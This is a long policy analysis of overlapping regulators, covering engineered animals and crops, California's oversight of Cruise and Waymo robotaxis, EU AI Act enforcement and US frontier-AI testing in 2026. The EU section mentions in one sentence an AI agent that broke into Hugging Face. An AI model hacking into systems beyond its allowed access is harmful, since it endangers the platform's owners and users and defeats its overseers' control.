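Opponents sued the FDA and lost in 2005. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused their request to reconsider in *International Center for Technology Assessment v. Thompson* (2006). The judge found no sign that the FDA had mistaken the limits of its power. The agency had chosen not to use that power, and courts generally can't review such a choice. The opponents also wanted the FDA to study the environmental effects and consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. The court held that those duties apply only when an agency acts, and the FDA had not acted.

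By default, a new animal drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. The FDA reversed this in practice when it announced that it would not regulate the fish, which also removed the checks that would have followed a formal approval. Split jurisdiction caused no noticeable delay, since the FDA answered within months. The case is also hard to describe as neglect, because the FDA did consider the fish and nobody had shown that it did any harm.

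California provided an independent check within its own borders, but local governments can't always do so. Three Hawai'i counties passed ordinances about the risks of engineered seed crops, and federal courts struck them down, holding that state law implicitly left the counties no room to act. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021) criticises those rulings because both federal and state regulation of the crops had significant gaps.

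### A mosquito that changed regulators

The British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes whose offspring die before they can breed. The mosquito control district in the Florida Keys wanted to test whether releasing them would reduce the numbers of *Aedes aegypti*, the engineered species, which spreads dengue and Zika. The FDA reviewed the insect as an animal drug. In August 2016 it concluded that a trial at Key Haven, near Key West, would have no significant effect on the environment. In a non-binding referendum that November, most Key Haven voters opposed the trial, although the county as a whole supported it. The trial did not go ahead at Key Haven.

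In October 2017 the FDA transferred responsibility for this kind of mosquito to the EPA. Under the FDA's guidance, the FDA would still regulate a mosquito intended to prevent disease as a drug, but the EPA would regulate one intended to reduce the mosquito population as a pesticide. Oxitec applied to the EPA, withdrew its application in late 2018, and applied again for a newer strain in which only the female offspring die. The EPA permitted trials in May 2020. The state of Florida approved them in June and the mosquito control district in August, and Oxitec released the first mosquitoes in spring 2021.

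Almost five years passed between the FDA's finding and the first release, but split jurisdiction explains only part of that time. The FDA took 14 months after its finding to settle which agency was in charge, and Oxitec then had to start again under a different agency and law. But the vote had already stalled the trial, and the newer strain would have needed a fresh review under any regulator. The state and local approvals came one after the other, but together they took less than four months.

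A company that needs only one federal approval can still lose time, because the agency responsible for that approval may change partway through. This is more likely when jurisdiction depends on a product's use and the product has two plausible uses.

### Edited pigs and edited crops

Gene editing can alter an organism's own DNA without adding any from another species. The FDA claimed authority over edited livestock under the law on animal drugs, while farm groups wanted the USDA in charge. In January 2021, a week before President Trump left office, the Agriculture Secretary and a senior health official signed a memorandum that would have moved most of this oversight to the USDA. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, refused to sign it and said he intended to disregard it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Advocacy groups, most biotechnology opponents, band together to urge FDA to restrict*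 (2021). Inside Health Policy reported that the FDA continued to use its authority.

In 2023 the White House was still mediating between the agencies over animals such as disease-resistant pigs and hornless cattle, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Will US consumers ever get to taste gene edited sirloin* (2023). In May 2024 the two agencies signed a new memorandum, FDA's *MOU 225-24-010*, on sharing information and cooperating. The FDA remained the lead regulator. It issued its final guidance on approvals in early 2025, eight years after the first draft, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Regulating Gene Editing in Livestock*. That April it approved a pig edited to resist a serious viral disease.

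This dispute was more about politics and territory than science. For over three years, developers were unsure which agency would decide, but the dispute may not have delayed the pig, because the FDA never stopped reviewing animals. The first memorandum had little effect because the agency that was supposed to give up power would not cooperate.

The rules for gene-edited crops changed twice while the same agency, APHIS, remained in charge. In May 2020 APHIS exempted many of these crops, including plants with small changes that conventional breeding could have produced. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the new rules because APHIS had broken the law on how agencies make rules, and the old ones returned, according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). A developer whose crop had been exempt in 2021 then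 had to find out whether the older rules covered it.

Those rules mainly cover organisms that involve a plant pest, such as a bacterium that supplied a gene, so they still do not cover many edited crops. Morrison Foerster's March 2026 roundup listed maize, tomato and lettuce plants from Decibel Bio that were confirmed as unregulated. But the developers' uncertainty came from one agency's flawed rulemaking, and a single national regulator for biotechnology could have made the same mistake.

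### Proposals for reform in 2026

In May 2026 the USDA asked the public whether engineered organisms pose any special risk as plant pests, and whether its general plant-pest rules could replace the separate rules for engineered organisms. In a comment titled *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America opposed replacing the separate rules until the office that runs the general rules has a comparable scientific framework.

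The USDA also planned to exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates. It meant to publish this proposal in July but had not done so by 3 August, according to National Law Review's *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026). The exemption would reduce overlap and save developers some paperwork. However, the EPA checks whether a pesticide is safe for people and the environment, while the USDA checks whether an organism could spread as a plant pest. The public would lose the USDA's check unless the EPA took it on.

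The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published 83 options for faster reviews in January 2026, 30 of them for the whole government (NSCEB, 2026). It had already recommended a White House office to coordinate the agencies, as Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* reported. Such an office could have settled the livestock dispute earlier, but only if it had the power to decide, because the White House was already mediating in 2023 and the agencies still took until 2024 to agree. The office would not have changed the vote in Key Haven or saved the 2020 crop rules in court.

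### Who decides about driverless taxis in California

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs approval from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where its cars may drive without a human at the wheel, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a commercial service. In November 2025, the DMV allowed Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, to drive in nearly all of southern California. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to take passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

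The federal safety agency, NHTSA, sets national standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not license taxi services. Cities cannot grant or refuse permits either, though their police and firefighters deal with the cars every day.

A driverless car service in California therefore needs permits from both state bodies to start, but either body can stop it by suspending its own permit. NHTSA can also act against a defective car. Both the joint approval requirement and these separate powers to intervene favour caution.

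### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what happened next, on behalf of the two companies, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Senior staff were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. They planned to show officials a 45-second video and answer any questions, without mentioning the dragging unless officials asked.

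| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They saw the video clearly and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. | They had no power over Cruise's permits. |
| NHTSA | Connection problems disrupted the video, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. It sent a copy within hours. | It opened an investigation on 16 October. |
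| DMV | Connection problems disrupted the video, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. | It obtained the video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee telephoned but did not mention the dragging. | It obtained the video on 19 October and on 1 December ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. |

The DMV requested the video in writing on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed the agency different footage, without the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials noticed and insisted on the original. The CPUC's analyst and the Cruise employee who telephoned her disagree about whether he offered to show her the video.

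The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. If so, a second authority made up for what the first had missed, as Landau hoped, but slowly. NHTSA had the video ten days before the DMV did, and the city officials who knew most on the first day had the least power to act. A shared file for serious crashes would have given the DMV the video on 3 October, but it might not have shortened the 11 days the DMV took to suspend the permits after receiving it.

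The authorities' checks were also less independent than one might expect from the number of authorities, because they all relied on Cruise for the footage and the explanation. Officials in the meeting where the video played properly watched it up to half a dozen times and worked out for themselves what had happened. Those in the other meetings all missed the same thing, as the architect and the building inspector did at Grenfell.

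Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the firm was also still reviewing documents. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead officials, though some employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a month later.

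### Waymo's freeway bar

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused the rides, recalled all 3,871 of its cars for a software update and began returning to freeways in July.

The update did not solve the problem. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California until Waymo shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars may still use ordinary streets.

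This is a clearer case than Cruise of a state regulator providing useful backup to a federal one. A recall under the federal system had failed to fix the defect, and the California DMV, which needed nobody's consent, acted within six days of the new incidents. Measured from the first clear evidence in May, that action took almost six months, although the DMV had already taken some steps. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

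The DMV probably moved faster than it had against Cruise because it did not depend on the company's account. State patrol officers had seen one of the incidents, and millions of people had watched a video of it. New rules from April 2026 also let the DMV restrict part of a service, which requires less certainty than suspending a company's driverless permits altogether, as it had done with Cruise.

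The bar on freeway driving could still prove unnecessary. The construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and Waymo says its cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Some of its passengers may be less safe if they now travel on freeways with human drivers. But the 82 per cent figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around freeway workers.

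The DMV also has no power outside California. Waymo withdrew from freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas too, but it did so voluntarily (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If it had kept driving on them, the people working on those roads would have depended on NHTSA or their own state to step in, and each regulator might have waited for the other.

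## Who oversees AI in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, a 2024 law that the European Commission and the 27 member states share responsibility for enforcing. In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of those states had not finished appointing an authority to enforce their part of the law. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators. In both places, companies can release most AI products without asking any authority first, so a missing regulator usually leaves the public unprotected and does little to delay companies.

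### Models and systems

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it may run on somebody else's model. As Marcelin explains, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems.

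The Act bans a few kinds of system and requires others, such as chatbots, to tell people they are dealing with AI. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and assess their risks, but no developer needs the Commission's consent to release a model.

The AI Act's rules on models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Days before those powers began on 2 August 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The Commission can now also demand access to the most advanced models, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported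 that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July.

Each member state must appoint two kinds of authority to oversee AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can demand documents, order corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that test some systems before sale, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside testing.

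Harmful systems stay on sale in a country that has no market surveillance authority. If a country has no notifying authority, testing bodies there cannot get approval, so a company that needs a certificate may have to wait or go to a testing body in another country.

A national market surveillance authority can restrict a system in its own country without the other authorities' consent. It must notify them and the Commission, and if any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified, according to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS. National authorities therefore have more power to act in parallel than under the one-stop shop for privacy cases, where other authorities usually wait for the lead authority's draft decision.

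### Appointing the national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. Soon afterwards, only seven had named one, ECO News reported in *Portugal is not alone*. That October, only two of the 17 governments that answered a Commission survey had passed the national laws they needed, according to Bertuzzi's *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026* (2025).

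Each state must also name a single point of contact for the public and for other authorities. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states. Those in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final national adoption, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks these appointments, counted nine states with both kinds of authority in June 2026. Twelve others had made some progress, and six had appointed nobody. The newest count is in *Ευρώπη* (2026), from the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. In November, ten states had made only a provisional decision, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not named an authority. The other 11 states had finished, only two more than in June.

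The counts don't match exactly because they measure different things. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but Denmark was still missing from the Commission's list the following spring. Hungary is harder to explain, because the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 government decree that appointed both Hungarian authorities, yet the November count includes Hungary among the six states with none. The total may therefore be off by one or two, but most states were clearly late.

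Each government could appoint its authorities without waiting for the others, so coordination between countries does not explain the delay. Many had to pass a law first. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, but in June both chambers of parliament still had to vote on it. Estonia's minister for digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the delay there on the EU changing its AI legislation in the meantime, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She would also prefer a central EU authority, which may give Estonia less reason to hurry with appointing its own.

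The Commission can take legal action against a state that is late in appointing its authority, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so. Such a case puts pressure on the government but does not let the Commission do the missing authority's work itself, whereas the EPA could have taken over in Flint. Until the government appoints an authority, there may be no regulator able to act on a breach of the Act, unless another one, such as a data-protection authority, has its own power over the case.

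### Two thousand authorities

CMS counted about 2,000 authorities, even though states were struggling to appoint theirs, because the Act gives much of the work to existing regulators. The authority that already inspects lifts or toys also checks the AI inside them, and financial regulators check AI that banks use. The figure appears to come mostly from the Commission's lists of product regulators, which cover 38 categories, including tobacco and crystal glass. The count also includes the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira.

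The Commission's figures show that most member states missed the deadline, although CMS took these lists to mean that they had met it. Austria, for instance, can have many product inspectors but nobody in charge of checking a program that ranks job applicants.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) uses a narrower definition and counts 72 bodies with dedicated roles under the Act in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. This count is a better guide to who will do the new work, but it is still rough. It includes Austrian and Belgian bodies that had not been formally appointed as of June, and 41 market surveillance authorities looks low when Ireland alone has 15. About two-thirds of the countries divide the work among several regulators.

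In 2025 Ireland gave market surveillance powers to 15 existing bodies and named four notifying authorities, among them the medicines regulator and the communications regulator. The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment became the single point of contact. The government also planned a national AI Office, due by August 2026, to coordinate the other authorities and take over as contact point.

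Ireland relies on regulators who already know their industries. A financial regulator, for example, understands lending better than a new AI agency would. Dividing the work by sector should also limit duplication. But a program that advises patients on both treatment and health insurance could fall under two regulators, and each might expect the other to check it. The coordinating office therefore matters most for products that do not fit one sector. Cyprus avoids this problem by making its Commissioner of Communications the contact point and giving it both roles, but that office then needs expertise in every field.

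### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave the AI Office more power over AI systems and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law came into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

The AI Office is now the only authority that can enforce the Act against the provider of a system if that company, or another in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model behind it. The same applies to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves several sensitive areas to national authorities, as these invented cases illustrate:

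| System | Who enforces the Act against its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that built the model | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring program that another company builds on the same model | National authority |
| A toy that runs on its maker's own model | National authority |
| A safety system for a power grid, from the company that built the model | National authority |
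| A bank's lending program, built on the bank's own model | National authority, usually the financial regulator |

The law also makes exceptions for systems that police forces and border agencies provide and systems that courts use. A separate company that uses the developer's chatbot to rank job applicants answers to a national authority, while the developer answers to the AI Office. If the chatbot discriminates, the two authorities may have to work out whether the fault lies in the product or in how the company used it.

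The AI Office's exclusive power avoids duplication but removes a backup. A national authority that finds a problem in one of these systems can no longer act against the provider, but can instead send the Office a request with its reasons. The Office then has up to four months to say it will act or explain why it won't.

A written answer by a fixed date is the kind of safeguard that was missing in Flint. But four months is a long time to wait when millions of people may be using the product. The deadline also covers only the reply, not the investigation. National authorities must send their requests through their country's single point of contact, so a state that has not appointed one cannot easily use the procedure.

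Another change in the Omnibus could open a gap in the rules for AI in machinery. To stop two sets of rules from applying to these products, the Omnibus leaves them mainly to the law on machine safety. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. If the Commission is late, the overlap will have ended before the replacement requirements are ready.

The Omnibus moved the main high-risk rules to these dates:

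| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in areas such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement may permanently exempt some systems. The rules generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring program released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Companies therefore have a reason to release such systems early, though they may lose the exemption if they update their products often. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must eventually comply.

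### Late standards or late authorities?

The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance and to late national authorities, but does not specify how much each contributed. The order of events suggests that the late standards mattered more.

A harmonised standard sets out in detail how companies can meet a legal requirement. European standards bodies write it, and the European Commission checks it against the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies can comply without a standard, but they have to work out for themselves what is enough.

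The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. A timetable from the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if every member state had appointed its authorities on schedule, companies would have had almost no time to use the standards before the rules applied.

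To speed up their work, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if an earlier consultation had gone well, and to leave any remaining comments for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Skipping the vote removed what Pressman and Wildavsky call a clearance. Even so, the quality management standard did not take legal effect until 14 October 2026, more than ten weeks after the original date for the high-risk rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

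The Commission's public explanation also focused on standards. When Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, announced the proposal in November 2025, she said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Her statement is weaker evidence than the timetable, because the Commission may have preferred not to blame the governments whose votes it needed.

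The Act's new transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, even though most member states had not finished appointing the national authorities that help enforce them. This suggests that late appointments alone would probably not have led the EU to postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months. The comparison is imperfect, because the transparency rules are simpler and the Omnibus gave existing systems four more months to start marking AI-generated content.

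Political pressure may also have contributed to the postponement. TRT World cites media reports that large technology firms had lobbied for looser rules and that the American government had raised concerns. Late standards gave the EU a practical reason for a delay that these groups already wanted, so it is hard to tell how long the postponement would have been without their pressure.

### Britain's sector regulators

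In a March 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom's government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own fields, so it did not need to appoint new AI authorities. The principles concern safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. They are not legally binding, and each regulator relies on the powers it already has. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in financial services, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices.

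This approach avoids the long wait for new appointments, but it leaves any gaps between the existing regulators in place. Recruitment, for instance, has no regulator of its own. If a program unfairly rejects job applicants, the data-protection regulator can examine how it used their personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can examine whether it discriminated. Neither is responsible for checking hiring programs in general.

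Four UK regulators coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, the data-protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications, set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. They plan projects and do research together. In 2024 they began a one-year trial of a service for companies whose questions concerned more than one of them. A company could ask once and receive joint, informal advice.

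The forum cannot make rules or overrule its members. Coordination may be enough when they agree, but AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks for a user, could create harder cases. Suppose an agent reads a user's emails, uses them to fill in an insurance application, and buys an unsuitable policy because of a fake review. The data-protection regulator could look into the use of the emails, the Financial Conduct Authority into the sale, and the Competition and Markets Authority into the review. The forum could help them agree on who should go first, but it could not order any of them to take the case.

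None of the four has general power over the release of an advanced AI model. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. A regulator can step in if a model breaches the law in the regulator's own field, such as data protection. If a model is dangerous in some other way, there may be no regulator with the legal power to act.

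In July 2024 the UK government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had already proposed a bill to create an AI Authority, which would look for gaps between regulators and make their approaches more consistent. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the general election. Lord Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, though private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

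## Who oversees advanced AI in the United States

Congress has not passed a general AI law, and no federal law requires developers to get permission before they release an advanced AI model. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, while officials disagreed about which agency should do the testing. Several states have passed their own laws on the largest developers, and the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

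### The withdrawn announcement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it signed voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

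The announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report based partly on unnamed officials, says the White House had asked CAISI to delete the announcement because it would conflict with an order the President was about to sign. CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies.

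In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI was still expected to test models and share its results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

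### Who decides what under the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian ones. The order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

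| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design secret tests of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST, among others |
| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials |
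| Design the voluntary review with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser and NIST, among others |
| Choose "trusted partners" who get a model early | Developers and the government together | Not specified |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |
| Decide whether to release a model | The developer | Nobody |

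The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent, NIST, must be consulted about the tests but not about which models they cover.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The order does not specify what happens if the tests reveal a danger, and it rules out using the review as a basis for compulsory licensing. If the agencies disagree or run out of time, the developer may go ahead with the release.

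Slow coordination therefore reduces the agencies' testing time instead of delaying the developer. Four teams testing a model one after another would have about a week each, while four working in parallel would each have the full 30 days.

The order may also leave gaps. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Because the tests concern hacking, the order might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

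### Commerce takes two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had released Fable, a version with more safeguards, that same week. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The company called the government's actions overblown.

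OpenAI faced a milder intervention. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after what had happened to Anthropic, and that the review is therefore voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a strong critic of the administration, but the dates support its point that the government was influencing releases in a way the order had disclaimed.

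This may not amount to a licensing system. The government intervened against particular models, and both companies eventually released theirs widely. A developer that heard nothing from the government could still launch its model. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without invoking an existing statute. Export controls rest on a statute, though Congress wrote it mainly to control what leaves the country.

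The episode also shows that the order is a poor guide to which agencies hold power over a model. Commerce had only a consultative role in the review, but it forced two models off the market. A developer could satisfy the NSA and still face action by Commerce, because the two have separate powers.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against that designation, although a related case continued. Gold reports that Anthropic was meanwhile working closely with the White House, so the government was not treating the company consistently.

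### A framework that few people could read

The three lead agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the tests and the coverage threshold secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

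Some of the contents leaked the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This matters because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot take back copies of an open one.

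Various officials, rather than one office, are to review each model. This could bring in more expertise, but outsiders don't know whether the framework assigns each danger to a particular official. If it doesn't, each official may assume that a colleague has examined a given danger. On 12 August Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The agencies had met their deadline without fully deciding who would test the models.

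The NSA was less hesitant. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish the framework, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than ten weeks after the deadline. The White House had chosen not to release the finished text, so divided authority does not explain the delay. But secrecy makes divided authority harder to manage. A company that was not invited to the August briefings can't tell which agency to approach, and Congress can't check whether there are dangers that no agency is responsible for.

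### The White House takes over

In late September the administration turned to what the President called "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June, when the President ordered government scrutiny of models before release.

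The President also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with support from the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the government's personnel office and from the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four runs an agency that the June order put in charge of the review, although Clayton oversees one of those agencies, the NSA. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's, according to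 Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Control over CAISSI was shifting at the same time. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Two officials, each with reason to defend their own side, gave different accounts. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, while a senior Commerce official said that the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

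*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) cited two former officials who said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think CAISSI might gain influence and money from being closer to the President. The informal arrangement would also make it hard for Congress to tell whether the Commerce Department or the White House was supervising the work if CAISSI missed a danger.

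### Signs of cooperation

The agencies cooperated in some ways. The NSA already worked with CAISI before the order, and the three lead agencies finished the framework in 60 days even though they had to write it together. In June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI continue side by side and let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

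Budd's proposal would preserve a useful second check. The NSA knows more about hacking and can use classified intelligence, and outside researchers can find mistakes in CAISI's work if they are allowed to read it.

The Super Intelligence Force has also got companies to accept deadlines for carrying out the accord. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and the President called it "morally binding".

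The FTC, by contrast, can act without the companies' agreement. It has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Because it relies on existing consumer law, it does not have to wait for officials to settle their dispute over tests. But this power is best suited to misconduct that has already happened, and it does not give the FTC the job of testing unreleased models.

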